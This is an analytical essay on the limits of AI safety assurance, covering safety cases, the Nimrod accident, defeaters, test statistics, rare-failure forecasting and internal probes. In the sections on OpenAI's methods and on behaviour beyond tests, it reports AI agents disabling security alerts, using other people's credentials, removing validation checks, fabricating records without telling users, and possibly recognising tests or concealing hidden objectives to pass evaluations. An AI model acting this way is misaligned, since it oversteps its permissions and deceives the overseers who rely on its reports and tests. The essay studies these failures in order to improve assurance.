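# Is AI safety assurance limited by measurement or by its core assumptions?

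## What does a safety case claim, and where can doubt enter it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Before releasing one, its developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. The results do not justify a release by themselves, so someone has to explain why they make it acceptable to release the model to the public. A safety case gives that explanation in writing, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

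Engineers wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The offshore oil industry adopted them after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha production platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, explains why the format spread. Officials used to write a specific rule for each known danger, usually after an accident, and the rules could not keep up with new machinery. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to make its own argument that the system is safe, and the reviewer starts by presuming that it is unsafe.

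Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for frontier models in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). A developer would write the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent party would review it, and a board of directors or a regulator would then decide. The researchers expected this to expose gaps, because a written argument is easier to attack than an unstated one. They also liked that a safety case must show that risk is acceptably low but lets the developer choose how, so it should outlast changes in technology that would make a checklist obsolete.

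It would also fill a gap in the safety frameworks that several companies had already published. These company-wide policies name dangerous abilities and set thresholds at which extra precautions begin. A safety case has to argue that a particular model is safe to release, which a framework can assume for any model below all its thresholds.

In the same year, Clymer and colleagues sorted the available arguments into four types in *Safety Cases* (2024). An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so given the measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system behaves well even though it could do great harm, and a deference argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers. They ordered the four by how powerful the systems are, with inability arguments for the weakest. Researchers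 at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, later used the scheme to build a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks and sketch a control argument. Developers now use safety cases too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies, and OpenAI has guidelines for safety cases about training.

Safety cases have been criticized since before they were used for AI. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a long-standing complaint that they create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, objects that the format harms people's reasoning and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting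 evidence.

### How the parts fit together

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. Their example is a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year. The evidence includes an evaluation report, a report from outside testers who tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, and experts' views on which abilities would be dangerous. None of these documents could contain a measurement of a probability that low. The argument has to show that the evidence supports the figure, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch does this.

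Tim Kelly, the York engineer whose work underlies much of the Military Aviation Authority's manual, held that argument and evidence depend on each other. An argument has no foundation without evidence, and readers have to guess what even a large body of evidence shows if no argument explains it. He thought people usually neglect the argument. Feakins and colleagues found an example in the AI literature, where one published framework places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence bears on that claim.

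In a hypothetical safety case, a developer wants to offer a model, M, to the public through a chat service for twelve months. The top claim is that M will not enable an unskilled person to break into a hospital's computer network during that time. This claim rests on two sub-claims. The first is that an unskilled person could manage the break-in only if M carried out the whole chain of steps from first access to full control. The second is that M cannot carry out that chain. Interviews with security specialists support the first sub-claim. Evidence for the second comes from a test in which testers set M to work on a practice network two hundred times and it never completed the chain.

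If both sub-claims are true, the top claim follows. The weak point is lower in the argument, in the step from "M never completed the chain in two hundred attempts" to "M cannot carry out the chain". To accept that step, a reader has to suppose that M would also fail to do for an attacker whatever it failed to do for the testers. This is an assumption, a statement that the argument needs but does not prove. Every safety case contains assumptions, and good ones include them in writing. Buhl and colleagues, for example, state how much improvement in the model their imaginary case allows for and require a new case once the model exceeds it. In the case for M nobody wrote the assumption down, so a reviewer who checked each line of the document would find nothing wrong.

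### The Nimrod

An assumption that went unexamined in this way contributed to the loss of Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 it finished refuelling in the air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within ninety seconds the crew received a fire warning, and a few minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all fourteen people aboard. Fuel had got into a bay in the lower fuselage, where a hot-air duct ignited it.

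The aircraft had a safety case, which 2002 regulations required for military aircraft to identify catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led a two-year inquiry for the Defence Secretary, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

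He found a document full of gaps and false statements. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. The fire hazard from the hot-air duct, number H73 in the list, was among them, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes the factual errors. The compilers wrote that the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had neither. They wrote that the duct carried hot air only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight. They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight on operational aircraft.

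Haddon-Cave attributed the poor work to a belief, shared by all the organisations involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They expected the safety case merely to document what everyone already knew. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he gave this belief as his first example of an unchecked assumption.

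The thirty years were some evidence of safety, but largely for an aircraft that was configured differently or flown less hard. The Review traces the fire to three design decisions. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system to supply extra air conditioning in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. When the safety case was under way, the dangerous combination had therefore been flying for roughly fifteen years, half of the record. The RAF had also begun to fly the aircraft harder in the late 1990s. A longer record would not have helped, since each further year without a fire would only have strengthened the belief that the aircraft was safe, up to the day of the last flight. Opening the bay and looking for the fire suppression system would have revealed more than another decade of safe landings.

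In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, still called safety cases invaluable when used properly. But he thought that a document meant to show that a system is safe tends to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He wanted its writers to argue instead that they had the risks under control, and proposed the name "risk case" to keep them focused on that. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered the idea and rejected it.

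### Rebutting and undercutting

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater, and they distinguish two main sorts. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. The Nimrod safety case faced both. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the Review says should have been a wake-up call. The rupture was a rebutting defeater because it was a direct reason to think that the type was not safe. The design changes of 1979 and 1989 are an undercutting defeater for the thirty-year record, because they mean that early safe flights give little evidence about the aircraft as it stood in 2004, even though they do not show that it was dangerous.

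A reviewer can easily miss an undercutting defeater, because nothing has gone wrong yet and every statement in the document may be true. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares the search for defeaters with the search for hazards in a machine, and recommends it as a way to counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what fits one's belief. The current standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, has symbols for recording defeaters. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how an analyst can mark any part of the diagram as challenged and label the challenge as rebutting or undercutting. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also advises assessors to put their sources of doubt in the diagram, where a reader will see them.

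*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires a team that finds a defeater to either refute it with evidence or, if it stands, change the argument or the AI system. The case remains incomplete until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as residual doubt. A team can accept a defeater too readily. The ministry's team disposed of H73 by rating it tolerable. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore asks analysts to record why they dismissed a defeater and which beliefs about the data and operating conditions they relied on, so that a later reviewer can reopen the question when conditions change.

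Papers differ in how broadly they use the term "undercutting." In *Assurance 2.0* it includes evidence too weak to justify the confidence that the claim requires. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) reserves it for a flaw in the inference, where the premises could all be true and the conclusion still false, and calls reasons to think that evidence is unreliable "undermining defeaters." The broader usage puts the complaint that a test was too short in the same category as the complaint that it was the wrong test, even though they need different remedies.

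A critic of the case for M might say that two hundred attempts are too few, since a run of failures puts only a loose upper limit on how often M would succeed. The critic might also question the elicitation, which is the effort to bring out a model's full ability during a test. Perhaps the testers gave M an hour per attempt and no specialised software, when an attacker would give it a week and the best tools available. Both are doubts about evidence, because the critic accepts that an adequate test would support the sub-claim but says that this one was inadequate.

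Suppose the testers answer both complaints. They run M two million times, with a week for each attempt and the best available tools, and it still never completes the chain. The top claim covers twelve months. In the ninth month, someone outside the company may publish new software that breaks the chain into pieces M can handle, and a test in the first week cannot include tools that do not yet exist. This doubt is about the inference, because even a perfectly measured result does not support the claim for the whole year. Buhl and colleagues address the same problem in their illustration by leaving a margin for a year's expected improvement in such tools, which they would base on a forecast. The repair requires a different kind of evidence and a narrower scope, and more trials would not provide either.

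The other sub-claim is also open to doubt. A person with a little skill may need M for only two of the steps, and testing whether M can complete the whole chain gives no evidence about that.

### A working test, and two positions

We can sort most of these doubts by asking whether any feasible result of a better test of the same kind could remove them. If so, the doubt concerns measurement, and the remedy is to run the better test. Otherwise, more testing of that kind won't resolve the doubt, and the developer needs other evidence or a more modest claim.

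It is not always clear what counts as the same kind of test. More attempts, longer attempts and more skilful testers clearly count, but examining how the developer trained M clearly does not. Other cases are harder to classify. For example, a critic might fear that M can recognise a practice network and performs below its ability when it does. More attempts on that network will not address this concern. A practice network that M cannot tell from a real one might, if someone can build it and show that M cannot tell the difference. Much of the disagreement between the two sides in this dispute is about whether such a network is feasible and whether using it would be a better test of the same kind.

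One view, which may be called the measurement position, is that better tests and measurements can close the remaining doubts about safety arguments. People who hold it need not think that present tests are good. They can say that an assumption is a statement about the world like any other, so an engineer who distrusts one should find a way to check it. The engineer can compare tests with records of use if a critic doubts that test behaviour carries over to use, or give the testers a model with a known dangerous ability if a critic doubts that they would have found one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for something similar in its 2024 research plan, which counts a failed attempt to break a safety measure as evidence only alongside a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the people attempting it were capable and had good reason to try. On this view, it is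 too early to call for a different foundation, because nobody has yet seen how far careful testing can go.

The conceptual position is that the arguments rest on some assumption that better tests of the same kind cannot support. Even the improved tests take the assumption for granted, so a good result is no independent reason to believe it. The Nimrod's flying record had this defect. People took each safe flight as a sign that the design was sound, but a flight on which fuel happened not to reach the duct looked exactly like a flight in an aircraft without the flaw. Holders of the conceptual position may still value testing highly. Feakins and colleagues, for example, say that existing evaluation methods could form an important part of a proper safety case. They object that developers argue for release on the ground that they found nothing wrong at the end of development. They compare aircraft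 engines, which are safe to use because of decisions that engineers took throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

My-side arguments of this sort are only as strong as the assumption they single out, and critics have singled out at least five:

- A model behaves in use as it behaved in the test.
- If competent testers look for an ability and do not find it, the model lacks it.
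- The property that the test measures is well defined, so that a score stands for something definite.
- A developer can show that a model is safe by examining it once it is finished.
- Evidence from weaker models still holds for stronger ones.

A critic who doubts one of these assumptions may accept another. Feakins and colleagues object to judging only the finished model, and believe that applying established safety engineering methods from the first design decisions to the system's retirement would fix this problem. In 2024, AISI was concerned about the step from weaker models to stronger ones. It thought capability evaluations were enough for that year's models, which it judged to lack the abilities needed for the most serious harms, but that nobody could yet write a full safety case for far more advanced models. It wrote that experience with weaker models would help, but that many details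 would differ. It also noted that researchers disagreed strongly on several questions, including whether a sufficiently capable model would try to subvert the measures meant to control it. If a model did try, its testers would also have reason to doubt the first two assumptions on the list.

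## How much can passing tests prove?

In the hypothetical case for M, testers made two hundred attempts and M never completed the chain. Before relying on that result, anyone who holds the measurement position will want to know the highest success rate consistent with two hundred failures, which can be calculated with elementary statistics. They will also want to know how likely the testers were to find the ability if M had it, which has to be estimated from the testers' own record of finding faults.

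OpenAI gives a developer's version of this position in *How we measure alignment*, its December 2026 explanation of how it checks that its models behave as intended. OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation it might face, so it relies on tests and observations in narrower settings. It says a central question for its research is how well these carry over to unfamiliar situations.

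### OpenAI's three methods

When OpenAI finds a way that a model fails, it often builds a fixed evaluation for it, with tasks and scoring criteria that it can reuse on every later model. The evaluations for GPT-6.2 check, for example, whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) gets round an explicit denial of permission, hides an obstacle from the user, or obeys unauthorised requests from other agents. Fixed tasks make models comparable, but they cover only failures that someone already knew about, and a model that recognises the test may act differently in use. In one study, OpenAI found that models with better scores on such a test also tended to behave better in production. The failure rates in the two settings differed, however, so the test could be used to rank models but not to predict how often users would see a failure.

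OpenAI also looks for misbehaviour in its models during training and when its own staff use them. In staff use, it found an agent that had disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. The tasks are real, but OpenAI lists several weaknesses. The mix of tasks keeps changing, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors miss things. A safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next, and OpenAI's researchers use models differently from the public. To keep the mix of tasks constant, OpenAI has new models continue old conversations, with identifying details removed, while another model simulates the tools' responses. Mistakes in the simulation can reveal that the setting is artificial.

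Some failures are too rare or too harmful to wait for, so OpenAI gives auditor agents a large computing budget to provoke them. The auditors change the task, watch the response and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI wants such audits to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases, though it says the work is still maturing. The findings are hard to turn into failure rates. Anthropic has run a similar search and calls its own frequency estimates a rough ballpark, because the searchers were deliberately looking for interesting failures.

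The case for this programme is that each method makes up for a weakness in the others. Fixed tests give repeatable rates, observation covers real tasks, and auditors give some reason to think a fault would have been found. Any failure that observers or auditors find can become a fixed test, so the list of known failures grows. OpenAI says the three together give stronger evidence than any one alone, but it does not say how much stronger.

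### What a clean run rules out

If each use of a model fails with probability p, the probability of a clean run, meaning no failures in n independent trials, is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one run in twenty would be clean, so statisticians call 3/n an upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. This is known as the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in 1983.

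Ten thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. This is an upper bound, not an estimate, so if the public then uses the model a million times, there could be anywhere from zero to 300 failures. For M, two hundred clean attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 1.5 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have a nearly 80 per cent chance of breaking in at least once.

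The upper bound on the failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so making it a hundred times lower takes a hundred times as many trials. Automated tests are fast enough to make this practical over a wide range. Three thousand trials without a failure are enough to claim a failure rate below one in a thousand, and a company can run them in an afternoon if each takes a few seconds.

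### Independence and representativeness

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any AI evaluation, as scientists do of other experiments, what it actually measured and which claims that supports. The 3/n bound describes the failure rate in the testers' trials, and it applies to public use only under two conditions.

The trials must be independent, so that each one gives as much new information as the last. Test writers often break this condition by producing many prompts (requests to the model) from one template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the usual correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Ten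 thousand prompts are worth about 2,900 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 300 failures in a million uses to about 1,000. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, but any positive correlation raises the ceiling.

Adaptive testing makes counting trials even harder. An automated auditor may rewind a conversation and try another branch, so the branches share a beginning. By Kaur's accounting, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. Published figures can also mix up the units. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, says that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter.

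Failures in use may also be correlated. If thousands of copies of a model share a fault and receive the same unusual input, three hundred failures could happen in one afternoon instead of being spread over a year. A bound on the average failure rate does not distinguish between these cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that tests on single agents cannot show how a large group of interacting agents would develop.

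The trials must also be representative, which means that testers draw them from the same mix of situations that the model will meet in use. Kaur gives the extreme example of a model that fails on every request of one kind and on no others. If that kind makes up almost none of the test and almost all of real use, a test of nearly any length will show no failures, and the failure rate in use will be close to 100 per cent. A clean test therefore gives no upper bound on the failure rate in use unless the developer has some reason to link the two rates.

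Kaur also measured how closely test prompts resemble real use. Prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, were about three times as similar to one another as they were to 9,089 real queries from a chat service. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the collections imitate attackers and the queries came mostly from ordinary users. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

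An attacker breaks both conditions on purpose. Attackers search for requests that work instead of drawing them at random, then repeat and share the ones they find. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 might mean that one odd phrasing in every few thousand always succeeds. For an attacker who has found such a phrasing and reuses it, the failure rate is 100 per cent. Test results also stop predicting the failure rate when ordinary use changes, because even a very large test contains no tasks that people take up only after the release.

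The length of a conversation also affects what passing tests can prove. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and criticizes tests that consist of a single prompt. According to a passage quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Passing a million single-message tests gives an excellent bound on the failure rate for single messages, but not for longer conversations. Testing whole conversations would address this, so the problem is one of measurement, but it is difficult to solve because the number of possible conversations grows enormously with each turn.

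### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of proving very small failure probabilities long before AI developers did. A flight-critical component of an airliner should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion failure-free flights, which is about 3.4 million years of continuous running, or about 340 years with ten thousand test rigs.

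For this reason, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish such figures for software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers correct mistakes, also need too much testing. Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version fails, another can still work. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers may make mistakes at the same difficult points. To show by experiment that they do not, testers would have to measure joint failures at that very low rate, which takes as long as testing the finished system.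 In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli also found the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an observer starts by treating all possible failure rates for a system as equally plausible. After t years without a failure, the probability of another s years without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for ten years without failing therefore has an even chance of running for ten more. To have a 99 per cent chance of running for one more year without failing, it must already have done so for ninety-nine years.

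In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 1993 that statistical testing cannot demonstrate ultra-high dependability. The same paper reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

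Some claims about frontier models involve risks too low to establish from failure-free operation alone. For the risk of one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' example, that would take about thirty million years.

Other industries reach demanding targets by adding something to the tests. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler wanted engineers to use mathematical proof and to design flight systems that make it possible. They wanted each reliability calculation to involve only a few interacting components, and the ways those components can fail together to be simple. In medicine, Kaur recalls, regulators once took the absence of side effects in small drug trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, they began to require trials large enough to detect the harm in question.

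These additions depend on what engineers and doctors already know about the object. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that aviation and medical regulators deal with comparatively well-understood failures, in machines and bodies whose behaviour is limited by physics or chemistry. Developers of frontier models don't yet have equivalent knowledge of their systems. No one has formally specified "gives no useful help to an attacker", so no one can prove that a model meets that standard, and the parts of a large neural network interact far too densely for Johnson and Butler's rule to apply.

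The limit in the ultra-high reliability result is time. Enough trials would reveal the failure rate, but they would take thirty million years, and only feasible results count under the working test from the previous section. A defender of measurement therefore has to find a way to learn more from each trial.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure how close a model came to failing a test it passed. A model's replies vary when someone repeats the same request, so a request that drew a safe reply might have drawn a harmful one. The researchers call the chance of this the request's elicitation probability. Suppose a thousand requests all drew safe replies, but one had a 1 in 50 chance of drawing a harmful reply and the rest had a chance of less than one in a million. A count of failures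 wouldn't show this difference, but the elicitation probabilities would.

The method extrapolates from the most dangerous requests in a small sample to the most dangerous one in a large sample. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ should follow a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. The most dangerous request among n should have about the score that one request in n exceeds, so they set aψ + b equal to −log n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back into a probability.

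To test this, they had a model write 100,000 requests for each of nineteen dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model from which Anthropic trained each. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, so it erred more often on the safe side. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases.

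Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted three times in four when the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all requests, which can be high even when no single request is likely to cause one. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

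*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a related approach, using a dataset of 7,725 queries made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. From risk estimates on 30 per cent of the queries, the researchers reliably predicted how likely the other 70 per cent were to include one above a given level of risk. However, they were predicting for a set only a little more than twice as large, drawn from the same collection.

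Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the mix of requests the same in the test and in simulated use, did not study attackers who adapt, and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. Companies process billions of requests a day, six orders of magnitude more than a test of a thousand. The researchers expect the line to continue, but its slope is based on ten points and nobody has checked it that far.

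The method would also miss faults that have a specific trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains a particular phrase. The elicitation probability would be near one for requests with the phrase and near zero for all others. Unless the phrase turned up in the sample, the scores would not reveal the fault. Forecasting saves trials by assuming that the worst cases differ from the bad ones only in degree. That assumption is often reasonable for requests for dangerous recipes, but much less safe for faults that have a trigger.

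### What a pass does to the odds

So far the question has been how often a model fails. A reviewer may instead want to know whether the model has a serious fault at all, such as a disposition to sabotage its operator's work under some conditions. The answer depends on three numbers. The prior is the probability of a fault before the assessment. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the assessment finds the fault when the fault is present. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it reports a fault in a sound model. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a model which passes is nonetheless faulty:

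P(fault | pass) = prior × (1 − d) / [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior) × (1 − f)]

With a prior of 5 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and the denominator is 0.005 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86, so the fraction is about 0.6 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for poorer assessments, and for three passes in a row if the three assessments err independently.

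| Detection rate | Fault probability after one pass | After three independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.007% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the assessment flags faulty and sound models equally often, so passing it, even repeatedly, is no evidence that a model is sound. The number of prompts is not in the formula and matters only to the extent that it raises the detection rate. A very large assessment that covers the wrong situations may have a detection rate no higher than the one in the last row.

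Detection rates fall short of 100 per cent in practice. In 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which a model had internet access, and a later scan of those found a fourth case.

The right-hand column quantifies OpenAI's claim that several methods give more evidence than one. If three methods each find half of all faults and miss different ones, passing all three lowers the probability to 0.9 per cent. If they all miss the same half, it stays at 2.8 per cent, the same as after a single pass. Butler and Finelli describe the same problem with separately written programs. A model that recognises artificial settings might pass a fixed test, a replayed conversation and an automated audit for that one reason, so their agreement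 would show very little.

The inputs are also hard to obtain. The 5 per cent prior is a judgement, because no one has a long record of frontier models with and without serious faults from which to calculate it. With a prior of 20 per cent, a pass from the middle row would leave a 12 per cent chance of a serious fault. Testers can estimate the detection rate by planting known faults in models and counting how many an assessment finds, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

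### Kaur's boundary

Kaur connects this reasoning with sample sizes in a paper on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model. Kaur disagrees both with critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless and with companies that claim too much for them. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the factor by which the best possible result, for a given budget, could change the odds that a model is unsafe.

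The main calculation compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harm at a rate p and that it does so at half that rate. A clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by about e^(−np/2). If p is 1 per cent, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts cuts those odds by a factor of nearly 14, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If p is 0.1 per cent, the odds fall only to 77 per cent of what they were, so a reviewer who began at 50 per cent for the higher rate would move to about 43.

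How strong the evidence should be depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds that a system is unsafe and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. Kaur calculates that this regulator needs 915 clean prompts if the failure rate is 1 per cent, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. If no one can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a clean benchmark cannot even halve the odds when the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For categories of danger this rare, Kaur recommends looking for other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks, but does not claim that any particular danger is this rare.

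Kaur's theorem is less of an impossibility than its name suggests, because its boundary depends on the chosen budget of 100,000 prompts. A company that ran ten million prompts would lower the boundary by a factor of 100. Larger budgets are feasible, since Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of their nineteen substances.

Kaur's more useful finding extends the formula to any testing procedure, which lets it account for the testers' skill. The detection and false-alarm rates above become the chance that the procedure draws out harm from an unsafe model and the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If those rates are 90 and 10 per cent for an expert campaign, a single campaign that finds nothing gives as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts would for a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models,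 five campaigns that found nothing would together give less evidence than that single one. Companies often report how frequently an attack succeeds, but this figure alone doesn't show which kind of campaign they ran.

Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and no one has measured them for a real procedure. But they show that the impossibility result applies only to tests that sample rare failures passively, and does not rule out a search that sharply separates good models from bad ones. Kaur does not calculate ceilings for other evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings or trials of how much it helps people, but the two-rate formula applies to those too. For now, few readers could do even the simple version of the arithmetic, since Kaur found exact counts of both failures and trials for only one result in nine public reports on frontier models.

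### Do the limits reach beyond behaviour?

Seth and Sankarapu think that behavioural tests cannot settle some claims, however large the sample. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and concluded that governments increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and would not slip out of human control. Outside evaluators can mostly observe only a model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a rule assumes and the access evaluators have. Their reading of the rules is partly a judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for bias, robustness and narrow limits on ability.

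They argue that a model that conceals an objective throughout an evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so evaluators cannot tell from the record which model they have. This is an undercutting defeater and corresponds to the last row of the table, where a pass changes nothing.

The argument is valid for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. If concealment sometimes fails, the two records will differ on average, and a pass becomes evidence against concealment again. Suppose an assessment catches a concealing model 20 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. One pass would barely lower a 5 per cent prior probability of concealment, but ten independent passes would lower it to 1.6 per cent. Seth and Sankarapu seem to allow for this, because they say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden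 objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. The extent of concealment is then an empirical question, so their claim is weaker than the "cannot" in their title.

They want developers to supply evidence from inside the model as well. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to sort honest responses from deceptive ones. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They also cite a contest in which teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. That comparison does not isolate the value of the tools, since access to the data may have mattered as much.

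A probe is also a test with a detection rate. The published rates come from deceptions that researchers arranged, and they count responses rather than models. A probe may not do as well on a deception that nobody arranged, which is the problem of representativeness again. Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that it could replace one kind of weak assurance with another. In response, they would require three methods to agree: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether its refusals weaken, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Their agreement is most informative if the three methods err independently, which someone would have to show.

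Internal evidence can reveal a difference between models before it appears in their behaviour. If two models have behaved identically so far but will respond differently to the same input next year, with the same software around them, something inside them must already differ. An examiner with the right tools could find that difference today, but not from the record of outputs alone. It is less clear whether such tools exist. Seth and Sankarapu expect probes and smaller experiments to be practical now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while keeping the model's contents secret from the verifier. They think the full set of experiments on the largest models is still out of reach.

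A developer can also avoid the claim about hidden objectives by making a control argument, which relies on the monitoring and restrictions around the model. Seth and Sankarapu accept this as a separate and compatible approach, though they note that lawmakers often ask about the model itself. The developer still needs evidence that the monitoring works, and the same formula applies to a monitor that has raised no alarm as to a test that has found no fault.

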